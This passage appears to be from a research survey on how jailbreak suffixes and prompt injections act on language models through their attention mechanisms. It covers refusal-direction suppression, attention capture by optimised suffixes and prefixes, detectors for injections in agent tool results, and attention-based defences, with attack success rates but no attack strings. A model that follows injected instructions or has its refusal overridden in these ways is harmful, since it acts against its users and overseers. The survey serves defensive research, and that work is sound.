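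Lipschitz bounds can limit something else, namely how many different answers a prompt can determine at once. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, consider a prompt of freely chosen vectors placed before each of k queries. Prompts that lie close together produce nearly the same outputs, so a prompt of given length has a limited number of distinguishable settings. Every additional query multiplies the number of possible combinations of answers. If queries and answers are one token long, a prompt of m vectors cannot produce most combinations once

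k > m·log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε).

Here L is the transformer's Lipschitz constant, r is the greatest length of a token vector and ε is the permitted error. With r = 1, ε = 0.01 and L equal to a million, the limit is about 5.6 queries per prompt token. Because L appears inside a logarithm, the result stays informative even when L is very large. However, it doesn't limit how strongly a prompt can change a single answer, and an attack may only need to change one answer.

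Meyer and colleagues prove a second limit for unmasked attention that applies to prompts of any length, but it contains L raised to the number of entries per token. They say it extends straightforwardly to masked attention. But their proof uses finitely many balls to cover the set of all prompts, which is impossible if prompts of different lengths are infinitely far apart.

An inserted token can also have too little influence. Earlier researchers found that language models often make the same prediction with and without a negation, such as "dog" for both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of". Vuckovic and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model may be too smooth, so that inserting "not" hardly changes its internal vectors. If they are right, a model can be insensitive to a word that reverses a sentence's meaning, even though other tokens can dominate its attention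 heads.

### What a short prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat a prompt as a control signal and ask which outputs it can produce. They consider a single attention head that receives m fixed tokens and k added vectors of length at most M. Their theorem gives a condition under which no choice of the added vectors makes the head's outputs at the fixed positions equal a given target.

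The condition follows from the insertion formula. For one query, let o be the output without the added vectors, and let g be the sum of exp(score) over the fixed tokens. The new output is (1 − w)·o + w·v, where w is the total weight on the added vectors and v is the weighted average of their values. To match the target exactly, it must have no component perpendicular to the target, so the added values have to cancel the perpendicular part of o, written o⊥. This requires

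‖o⊥‖ ≤ (w / (1 − w))·‖v‖ ≤ k·(e^α / g)·‖V‖·M.

Here α is an upper bound on the score of an added vector, calculated from the norms of the query and key matrices and of the token vectors. If ‖o⊥‖ exceeds the right-hand side at any fixed position, the target is unreachable.

Suppose there are 1,000 fixed tokens with scores near zero, so that g is about 1,000, and an attacker adds ten vectors no longer than the fixed ones. If α is 2, the added vectors can cancel a perpendicular part of at most 7% of the maximum length of a value. If α is 8, the limit is about 30 times the maximum length, so the theorem rules out nothing, because o can never be longer than the longest value. The limit equals the maximum length at α = log(1,000/10), or about 4.6, so it also depends on how the scores compare with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

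Bhargava and colleagues also ran experiments on the openly available language models Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short passages from Wikipedia, chose a target token, and searched for a string of at most ten tokens that would make the target the model's top prediction when placed before the passage. They built strings of up to three tokens backwards, one token at a time. For longer strings they used greedy coordinate gradient, the search method used to find adversarial suffixes.

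| Target token | Models | Success with at most 10 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | All three | Over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | All three | Over 85% |
| Any token, chosen evenly from most to least likely | Falcon-7b | 46% |

The result for actual next tokens comes from 5,000 passages. Those tokens were often likely already, so the 97% is less surprising than it sounds. The last row is a harder test, since most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense as a continuation. Among the targets the search reached, the initial rank had almost no relation to the number of added tokens needed, and four or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens the top prediction. The failures don't prove that a target was unreachable, because a better search might have succeeded.

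The passages were only 8 to 32 tokens long, so ten added tokens made up between about a quarter and just over half of the input. At that length, averaging does little to dilute the added tokens, and Hahn's limit barely constrains their effect. Bhargava and colleagues list longer passages as an open question. They also did not measure attention weights, so the strings may have worked by drawing most of the attention in some heads or through the values they passed on. Their theorem does not show which, because it covers one head and an exact target vector, while the experiments required only that one token outscore the others after many layers.

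## Attention capture by adversarial suffixes in language models

A chat model wraps every user message in a fixed template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the message and the start of the reply. An adversarial suffix sits between the request and these template tokens. Because of causal masking, the suffix can influence the reply only through the template tokens and the reply's own tokens. The model predicts the first token of its reply, which often begins a refusal, from its vector at the last template token.

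In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a "refusal direction" for each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the average internal vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga, while removing it made them answer many harmful ones.

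They then gave Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba, 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The vector at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the unchanged instructions and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it closely resembled the vector for harmless instructions.

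The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention moved to it and they contributed much less to refusal. Random suffixes served as an important control, because any added text takes some attention weight from the rest. But Arditi and colleagues studied only one suffix on one model, and did not intervene on the attention weights to see whether refusal would return.

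### Cutting and restoring the route

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, intervened on attention. They studied Google's Gemma2-2B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient. The suffixes differed widely in how many requests they worked on. Some worked on many harmful requests that were not used to find them, and the paper calls these suffixes more universal.

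In one test, the researchers blocked attention from the last template tokens to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed.

This is weaker evidence for capture than it may seem. If the suffix is blocked in every layer, the template tokens have the same vectors as they would without it, apart from the shift in positions. The model then begins its reply as it would for the bare request, usually with a refusal. The same would happen with any suffix, however much attention it had drawn, and whether it worked by capture or by some other kind of steepness.

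The test does show that the attack works mainly through an indirect route from the suffix to the reply. The reply's tokens could still attend directly to the suffix, but this was almost never enough for an attack to succeed.

In the reverse test, Ben-Tov and colleagues recorded the attention layers' outputs at the template positions during successful attacks and copied them into the same positions in failed attempts. This restored most of the attacks' success.

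Part of this result also follows from the architecture. Template tokens have the same embeddings in every prompt, so their vectors can differ between prompts only because of what attention adds. Copying all the attention outputs at these positions would therefore reproduce the vectors exactly, along with the first token of the reply. The later tokens are not guaranteed, because they also attend to the failed prompt. The model mostly complied anyway, so the vectors at a few template positions largely determine whether it refuses. But an attention output combines weights and values, so neither test shows which of them the suffix relies on.

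Suffixes cause changes at the same place in newer models. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares the vector at the last special token before the reply with and without a suffix, in several models including Qwen3-8B. The suffixes consistently moved this vector towards features associated with generating harmful content and disclosing secrets.

### A score for capture

To measure how far a suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score, which takes account of values as well as weights. Let y be the output of an attention layer at one position. It is a sum over tokens and heads, in which token j contributes its value v_j, multiplied by its attention weight p_j and by the matrix O with which the head writes to the residual stream. For a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, the total contribution is

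c_T = Σ_heads Σ_{j in T} p_j·O·v_j.

The contributions of all the groups add up to y. The dominance score is the share of y that group T supplies, measured along the direction of y:

D_T = c_T·y / ‖y‖².

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 0), the request (0, 1) and all other tokens together (1, 1). Then y is (4, 2) and ‖y‖² is 20. The suffix has a score of 12/20 = 0.6, the request 2/20 = 0.1 and the other tokens 6/20 = 0.3. The scores sum to one, but a group's score is negative if its contribution has a negative dot product with y. If the request contributed (−1, 1) instead, y would be (3, 2) and the request's score would be −1/13, or about −0.08.

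By this measure, the adversarial suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added texts and suppressed the request's contribution. Some suppression is unavoidable because the shares must sum to one.

A suffix with a ratio of 1.5 can still supply less than half of the output. If an ordinary added text supplied 30%, the suffix would supply 45%. An attacker also has a reason to avoid complete capture, because if the suffix supplied everything that attention adds at the template positions, their vectors would contain no information about the request, and the reply might begin on another subject. The attack succeeds only if the model complies and stays on topic, so the suffix has to displace the content that leads to refusal more than the content that identifies the task.

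### Capture and universality

The insertion formula, o′ = (1 − w)·o + w·v*, gives a reason to expect that suffixes with a larger share of the attention output work on more requests. Suppose the same suffix follows two requests whose outputs without it are o₁ and o₂, and gets the same weight w and value v* in both cases. The output then depends less on the request as w grows, because the difference between the two outputs shrinks from o₁ − o₂ to (1 − w)·(o₁ − o₂). Half of the difference remains at w = 0.5, and a tenth at w = 0.9.

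This argument is exact only in the first layer. The suffix comes after the request and can attend to it, so from the second layer onwards its values may differ between requests.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found, as expected, that suffixes with stronger capture tended to be more universal, meaning that they worked on more requests. In layer 20, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.55, where 1 would mean that both put the suffixes in the same order. Capture in this layer therefore accounts for about 30% (0.55²) of the variation in the ranking by universality.

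The correlation could have a common cause. For example, a more successful search might yield suffixes that both draw more attention and work on more requests. But Ben-Tov and colleagues also report using their findings to make suffixes more universal, up to five times in some cases, without additional computation. This makes it less likely that capture is only a by-product of a good search.

A steep function can explain why some suffix changes the answer to a given request, but the smoothness account does not predict that suffixes supplying more of the attention output will work on more requests.

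The refusal direction offers another explanation of universality. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) used statistical analysis to study when suffixes transfer to new cases. Successful transfer was related to how strongly a prompt activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes the model's internal vector away from that direction, and how far it shifts the vector perpendicular to it. Transfer was only weakly related to how similar the prompts were in meaning.

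This explanation is compatible with capture, because a suffix can change the vector at the last template token only through attention. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects the two more closely by showing that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks, and that their contributions lie along the refusal direction and gradually suppress refusal from layer to layer. Strengthening the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so an 84% reduction would take a success rate of 50% to 8%.

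### Larger models and other kinds of attack

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the loss of attention in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each head, they added up the attention weights from the last input token to the harmful request, then divided this total by the total for the same request with nothing added. A ratio of 0.5 means the request has lost half its attention.

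The request lost attention in all four models as greedy coordinate gradient improved a 60-token suffix. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio of attention on the request with the suffix to attention without it, over all heads and layers, fell from about 0.8 with the 60 unoptimised tokens to about 0.3 at the end of the search. If the query and the request's keys are unchanged, this ratio is exactly 1 − w, where w is the total weight on the suffix. For a head at the median, w would therefore have risen from about 0.2 to 0.7. By the formula for the score a new token needs, each suffix token's score would have to rise by about 2.2 points, if all rose equally.

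Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other kinds of attack, one that surrounds the request with readable text and one that fills the prompt with example conversations. They replaced randomly chosen parts of the added text with a placeholder, varying the share from none to all. The more of the added text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. The length stayed roughly the same, so the number of added tokens cannot explain the trend. But the replacements also removed meaning, and coherent text could make a model more likely to comply and, for a separate reason, draw attention away from the request.

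The pattern has exceptions. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports successful attacks in which the optimised tokens come before the request and attention at most layers stays mainly on the request.

If the model attends less to a harmful request, its internal vectors might also represent the harm more weakly. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) finds evidence that various effective attacks noticeably reduce a model's perception of how harmful a prompt is. Earlier results conflict on this point. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes strongly suppressed the refusal direction, but they note that a 2023 study found a model's representation of harmfulness almost unchanged by such suffixes. Both findings could be right, because a model may recognise harm and still fail to refuse.

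Larger models may be harder to attack with adversarial suffixes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compares models of several sizes, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and finds that direct suffix attacks succeed less often on the larger ones. It also finds much higher success rates when attacks are judged by the opening words of the reply than when GPT-4o judges the whole reply. A suffix that acts through the last template tokens most directly affects those opening words, so judging by them probably exaggerates its success.

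Measuring attention requires access to a model's internals, and most of these results come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. These may be the models on which suffixes work best.

### Defences that act on attention

If a suffix works by contributing an unusually large share of the attention output, limiting the largest contributions should weaken it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by scaling down the top 1% of contributions. The attacks' success rate fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models, while scores on tests of general usefulness fell by about two points or less. The method selects contributions by size, so it does not require identifying which tokens an attacker added.

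This intervention is more informative than cutting the route, because the template tokens can still attend to the suffix and 99% of the contributions are unchanged. A suffix that relied on many small contributions should still have worked. The procedure acts on contributions and not on attention weights alone, so it does not show whether a contribution is large because of a high attention weight or a large value.

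Optimised suffixes can also be fragile, so many disturbances to the computation would break them. Hu and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt. On prompts that had all succeeded before, it reduced the average success rate to 29% without using attention to choose which characters to change. Scaling down a random 1% of contributions, or a random 1% of those from the suffix, would help show how much Ben-Tov and colleagues' result depends on choosing the largest contributions.

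The test used suffixes optimised for the undefended models, so the reduction does not show how well the defence would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker would search for suffixes that work even when the largest contributions are scaled down. Some attacks succeed with little visible capture, which suggests that this search could sometimes succeed.

Hu and colleagues reported an adaptive test of their own defence, Attention Sharpening. The defence divides the attention scores by a number T below 1, which widens the gaps between them, and then rescales the weights so that the total weight on the input stays the same. The table shows the results on prompts that had all succeeded against the undefended models. The win rate is the percentage of ordinary prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the tested model's reply to that of an older OpenAI model.

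| Model | Attack success with defence (%) | Win rate without defence | Win rate with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 28 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

The defence remained effective even when suffixes were optimised against the defended models, particularly on models that had been easier to attack without it.

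It is not obvious why sharpening should help, because it favours whichever token is ahead and so can make capture worse. Suppose one token of the request and one token of the suffix share all the weight. Halving T squares both weights before they are rescaled. If the request's token leads by 0.6 to 0.4, its lead grows to 0.69 to 0.31, but if the suffix's token leads by 0.7 to 0.3, the request's share falls to 0.16.

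Hu and colleagues therefore propose two ways the defence might work. Attention may return to the harmful request, which leads to a refusal, or it may concentrate so heavily on the added text that the model no longer processes the request and cannot answer it. In the second case, the attack fails because the added text captures too much attention, which fits the earlier argument that a successful suffix must leave some attention on the request. Attack success alone does not distinguish the two explanations, since the attack fails under both.

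Worst-case steepness also does not easily explain the effect of sharpening. Dividing scores by T is equivalent to dividing the matrix A by T, so at T = 0.4 the second term in the bound for a single position, ‖V‖·(1 + 2‖A‖R²), becomes 2.5 times as large. The bound therefore rises while attack success falls. This does not refute an account based on local steepness, because the model may still have become less steep near these inputs, since attention is locally stable when one token has nearly all the weight.

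### Attention shifts under prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in material that a model processes for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it instead of the user's instruction. The inserted tokens usually form readable sentences. They compete with the user's instruction, whereas an adversarial suffix competes with the model's training to refuse.

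Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured how much attention weight the last token of the input gives to the original instruction. In some heads of Llama-3-8B, this weight was much lower when the data contained an injection, and much of the lost weight went to the injected instruction. They call this the distraction effect. Across several types of injection, those with higher success rates left less total attention on the original instruction. However, their measure does not correct for length, and a longer injection takes more weight even if its tokens have ordinary attention scores.

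They used this effect to build a detector. To find suitable heads, they used 30 generated sentences, each with and without a simple injected instruction. They kept a head if its average attention to the original instruction without the injection, minus four standard deviations, was larger than its average with the injection, plus four standard deviations. For example, a head with averages of 0.60 and 0.30 qualifies if both standard deviations are 0.03, because 0.60 − 0.12 is larger than 0.30 + 0.12. The detector averages the attention to the original instruction over these heads to get a focus score, and flags inputs with a low score.

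A detector developed by Hung and colleagues separated attacks from normal data better than existing detectors on two collections of short inputs, in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They concluded that the same attention heads reveal injections across different datasets and types of attack.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this conclusion on agents, meaning models that call tools and act on the results. They used the same five models and computed the focus score as the original code does, dividing the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and data. They also built a detector, AttnDA, which weights every head by how well it separates attacks from harmless inputs. It can therefore use heads whose attention to the instruction rises under attack as well as heads where it falls.

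The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5. "Synthetic" means the researchers set up the detector with the generated sentences, and "matched" means they used examples from the same collection as the test.

| Test collection | Attention Tracker, synthetic | Attention Tracker, matched | AttnDA, synthetic | AttnDA, matched |
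|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short texts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original detector again worked well on short texts but performed close to chance on AgentDojo, where the focus scores of attacks and harmless inputs largely overlapped. AgentDojo simulates tasks such as banking and places injections in long, structured tool results.

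Length would account for some of this. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens, the data have 50 and all attention scores are equal, so the focus score is 20/70, or 0.29. A 30-token injection must score 0.85 higher than the other tokens to halve the focus score. If the data have 2,000 tokens, the focus score starts at 0.01 and the injection must score 4.2 higher to halve it. An unusually long tool result can also lower the focus score as much as an attack does.

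Kawasaki and Lee also found that in Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended relatively more to the user's instruction when an AgentDojo input contained an injection. The original method discards all such heads. On the short texts and emails, nearly every head attended relatively less to the instruction, as expected. AttnDA's score of 0.94 with matched examples indicates that attention patterns still contained information about the injections in AgentDojo, but they did not show the general loss of attention to the instruction that Hung and colleagues had described.

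The AgentDojo sample had only 51 inputs. When Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training examples, about a quarter of the heads did not keep a consistent direction. The labels record only whether an input contained an injection, and a model may have ignored some of the injections. Poor detection therefore does not show that injections succeed without capturing attention.

*IterInject* (2026) found that in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the injected text received more attention in successful attacks than in failed ones. Hiding that text from attention in the middle-to-late layers made 32% of 28 successful attacks fail, compared with 14% for the early layers and 11% for the late layers.

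Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, edited a model's internal vectors instead of its attention. They compared AgentDojo runs in which the model obeyed an injection with runs in which it resisted, and estimated the directions in which the vectors differed. Edits along these directions reduced attack success when made at the injected text or at the positions just before the model's next action. Edits at random positions had little effect. The positions just before an action play a similar role to the last template tokens in a suffix attack, because in both cases the model is about to choose what to do.

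In longer runs with Qwen models, editing a single position became less effective at later layers, while editing the whole injected text or repeating the edit still reduced attack success. The injected instruction may have already spread to other positions by those layers, so that later tokens could pick it up without attending to the injected text.

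## When attention weight and influence come apart

Many findings on adversarial suffixes and prompt injections are measurements of attention weight, which is only one part of a token's influence. A token contributes its attention weight times its value vector, projected through the head's output matrix. A token with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its projected vector is large, and contributions that point in opposite directions cancel.

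### Weight, length and direction

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, split a token's share of an attention output y into three factors:

share_j = p_j · (‖u_j‖ / ‖y‖) · cos(u_j, y)

Here p_j is the attention weight and u_j is the projected value. The dominance score from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* is the sum of these shares over heads and over a group of tokens. In the following example, one head attends to three tokens and its output is (0.2, 0.2).

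| Token | Weight | Projected value | Contribution | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (−0.25, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | −50% |
| B | 0.1 | (4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 100% |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 50% |

Token A has 80% of the weight, but all it does is cancel half of B's contribution.

Trained models also combine large weights with short value vectors. BERT attends heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but earlier researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the length of its projected value vector, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The separator's short vectors largely cancelled its large weights, so it contributed little.

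Cunningham and Cirone measured how well the factors predict a token's share in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the proportion of variation each combination of factors explains.

| Factors used | First token | All later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Weight × length | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Weight × direction | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Length × direction | 0.73 | 0.02 |

Weight explains almost none of the variation for the first token and less than half for later tokens, where adding direction helps much more than adding length. Cunningham and Cirone also deleted the values of the tokens that each measure ranked highest. In all four language models they tested, predictions worsened most when they ranked tokens by share and least when they used raw attention weights. They left attention sinks out of this comparison because deleting those does disproportionate damage.

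Even a token's share of the output can understate its effect on a decision. Suppose a model refuses when the second coordinate of an attention output is positive, and the output without a suffix is (10, 1). A suffix that receives very little attention weight contributes (0, −2), which changes the output to (10, −1), so the model no longer refuses. The suffix's share of the output is only 2/101, or about 2%, even though its contribution is large along the coordinate that determines refusal.

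### Adversarial tokens in front of the request

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan adapted greedy coordinate gradient to optimise tokens placed before a harmful request. They used 100 requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest harmfulness score.

| Model | Success as prefix (%) | Success as suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10 | 11 |
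| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 94 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 | 40 |
| Vicuna-7B | 83 | 91 |

Prefixes worked about as well as suffixes on two of the models, better on Qwen2.5 and worse on the other two. Some strings also worked after being moved from the end to the front. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 succeeded on Vicuna for 24% of requests when left at the end and for another 49% only when moved to the front, so 73% of requests were broken by the string in at least one position.

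The researchers then averaged the attention weight that reply tokens gave to each adversarial token and each request token. With suffixes, the adversarial tokens received more attention in later layers. With prefixes, the request tokens received more in most layers, even though the attacks had succeeded, and the adversarial tokens received more only in early layers. The pattern appeared across all five models. A successful attack therefore need not draw the reply's attention away from the request through most of the network.

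Position may explain part of the difference. In both arrangements, later layers attended more to whichever text was closer to the reply. This also raises doubts about the suffix results, since a suffix could receive more attention partly because of its position.

Eddoubi and colleagues counted only attention from the reply, so they would also have missed a prefix's indirect influence through the request. Unlike a suffix, a prefix comes before the request, so the request's tokens can attend to it and their vectors can change as a result. A reply that attends mostly to the request may therefore pick up information that the prefix has already changed.

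The capture account could still hold if capture in the early layers is enough, since it changes the vectors that later layers use. The two-layer example shows that this is possible, but there is little evidence that it happens. The comparison included no unoptimised prefix, so any text in that position may receive the same early attention. With prompt injections, *IterInject* found that hiding the injected text from early layers stopped fewer attacks than hiding it from middle-to-late layers.

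The reply also makes the account harder to refute. A model with a thousand heads will usually have some that attend strongly to any given text, so finding high attention in some of them is weak evidence. A more specific prediction is that the attack would fail if attention to the prefix were blocked only in the early layers, but not if it were blocked only in later layers. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this.

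### Heads that attack text pushes in opposite directions

An attack can weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the request, or by adding vectors that point against refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, provide evidence of the second effect. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat under several kinds of attack, including adversarial suffixes and prompts filled with example conversations. They kept only pairs of prompts in which the model refused the plain request and answered the same request under attack. About 10,000 attempts yielded 176 such pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

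Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction in a middle layer back through the output and value matrices. This gave each head a direction along which its output contributes to refusal. A head's activation is the component of its output along that direction at the end of the instruction, expressed in standard deviations above or below the average for harmless instructions.

In Llama-3, attacks lowered the activation of 21 heads that normally respond to harmful requests and raised it in 17 others. Another 80 heads responded to harm and changed little under attack. More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, and most of the activated heads were in layers 5 to 12. Llama-2 showed a similar division. The counts depend on the threshold for how clearly a head must separate the types of input. A slightly stricter threshold leaves 7 suppressed and 8 activated heads in Llama-3,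 and a slightly looser one gives 45 and 51.

A head's output is a sum over tokens, so the researchers could split each activation into a part from the harmful request and a part from the text the attack added.

| Source of the contribution | Suppressed heads (median) | Activated heads (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | between −0.15 and 0.15 | between −0.15 and 0.15 |
| Attack text | about −1.5 | about +1.5 |

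The two groups of heads respond differently to the attack text but almost the same way to the request. Some difference was inevitable because the researchers grouped heads by whether attacks raised or lowered their activation. The size of the negative contribution is more informative. If attack text only displaced the request and otherwise resembled harmless text, it would lower a head's activation to about zero. A contribution of −1.5 means that the attack text's values point further away from refusal than those of harmless instructions. In the activated heads, attention to the same text strengthens the refusal signal. A suffix's total attention weight therefore does not determine whether it weakens or strengthens refusal.

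Capture may still be part of the explanation, because Yin and colleagues report each contribution without separating its weight from its value. To contribute −1.5, the attack text's values need to lie on average 1.7 standard deviations below those of harmless text if it has 90% of a head's weight, and 5 below if it has 30%. The request's small contribution in both groups could also result from a loss of attention.

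Yin and colleagues tested whether the suppressed heads cause the failure by subtracting 0.8 times each head's own refusal-related direction from its output on plain harmful requests. Doing this in eight of the suppressed heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 95% in Llama-3 and to 82% in Llama-2. The same kind of intervention in randomly chosen heads raised the rate to only 4% and 10%, even with about 20 heads changed. A small, targeted change to the outputs of a few heads is therefore enough to produce harmful answers, without any change in attention weights. Most of the suppressed heads are in early layers, so this lends some support to the idea that an early disturbance can decide the outcome. The experiment does not show that real attacks create that disturbance by capturing attention, and the researchers do not claim that attacks can succeed only by suppressing these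 heads.

The heads that stay active may explain how a model can recognise harm and still answer. When the researchers suppressed the activated heads during attacks, overall activation in the middle layers fell by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2. They also built a detector from internal signals that distinguish harmful from harmless requests. With Llama-3, it averaged 0.888 across ten test collections, where 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a model trained specifically to detect harmful content, averaged 0.880.

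### Suffixes in which most tokens matter

The term "capture" may suggest that one or two tokens take over a head and the rest of the suffix is filler. In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a suffix is filler. They trained a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each token along with the suffix, with a small penalty for keeping tokens. They then removed tokens with low multipliers and restored any whose removal made the attack worse.

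About 83% of the tokens had a high impact. Across three models, the method could remove an average of only 7.5% of the tokens from 30-token suffixes, or about two tokens. It removed 12 in the most compressible example. The attack's success rate stayed about the same, at 78% compared with 81% for the original. Punctuation and function words tended to have lower multipliers than words with more meaning.

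This result is consistent with a group of tokens capturing attention together, because removing any one of them would reduce the group's total weight. However, the multipliers measure importance to the attack, and a token can be important without receiving attention from the reply, for example by changing only the vectors of the suffix tokens after it. The search also adjusts all the tokens together at a fixed length, so a suffix may depend on most of its tokens even if a shorter one would have worked.

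### Why the first token gets so much weight

Large attention weights with little influence are common in language models. The first token, often a special marker for the start of the text, is usually an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave this token an average weight of at least 0.8. The proportion was 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. Judging capture by weight alone would therefore overstate the start marker's influence on these models.

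Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head cannot ignore every token when it has nothing useful to add. It can instead use a sink, putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is very short and so adds little to the output. One head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Among the value vectors available to this head, the start marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest.

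In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that some tasks require this solution. In his task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. If a single attention layer gave ordinary tokens substantial weight where the output must be zero, their values would have to be close to zero. But the layer needs those values to compute the average at the trigger, so it must put almost all its weight on the start marker at every other position. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must do this at some position. If the weights need not sum to one, a layer can solve the task without a sink.

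A sink still needs a high attention score. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token has unusually short keys as well as short values. It receives high scores because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes the dot products large even though the keys are short.

Cunningham and Cirone dispute that sinks are passive. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the other tokens' value vectors, which had a cosine similarity of about +0.2 with each other. The sink therefore partly cancels the combined contribution of the many tokens with small weights. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse, which suggests that the sink affects the output.

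Their geometric model also implies that a head's output is not always shortest when the sink has all the weight. If the sink's value vector is half as long as the average of the other value vectors and has a cosine of −0.2 with that average, the output is 0.50 times the average's length when the sink has all the weight, but only 0.41 times when it has 76%. A negative cosine strengthens this effect but is not necessary for it. If a sink value of the same length is at right angles to the others, the output is shortest at a weight of 80%, where it is 0.45 times the average's length.

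*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that similar-looking sinks can serve different functions, with some suppressing a head's output and others holding shared information.

### How sinks limit the spread of a change

A sink takes most of the attention weight, which leaves less for tokens an attacker might alter. If the sink has 80% of a query's weight, every other token has a fifth of the weight it would have without the sink, so a change in its value affects the output a fifth as much. A change that has to pass through two such attention layers has 4% of the effect it would have without the sinks.

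A sink also raises the score an inserted token needs to take a given share of the attention weight. Adding a sink that takes 80% of the weight multiplies the sum of exponentials by five, so an inserted token's score must be log 5 ≈ 1.6 higher than it would without the sink to take half of the total weight. If the sink takes 95%, the score must be log 20 ≈ 3.0 higher.

Barbero and colleagues derive a bound on how much a small change in one token can affect another after many layers. They multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, then add up the products. The bound leaves out the derivative of the softmax, so it covers changes in what tokens pass on but not changes in the attention weights. Attention capture depends on changes in the weights, so the bound does not rule it out.

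The researchers tested the effect in Gemma 7B by replacing one word, such as "greatest" with "best", and measuring how much the vectors changed throughout the network. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. However, Gemma was trained with the marker, so removing it could also make the model unstable for other reasons. In small models they had trained with the marker always first, removing it nearly eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model with such a high loss has largely stopped working, so the Gemma comparison probably overstates how much of the stability comes from the sink.

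Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on different context lengths. Models trained with contexts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common at longer lengths. This also fits their view that models use sinks to limit mixing, because longer texts have more paths along which a change can spread. Not all models depend on sinks, though. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) examined models that refine a whole passage in repeated steps and found that their sinks often move between steps and that masking them did little harm.

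None of these experiments used a string optimised to overcome the sink. Such strings may even exploit sinks, since *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* found that suffix tokens tend to become sinks.

### Repeated tokens mistaken for the first

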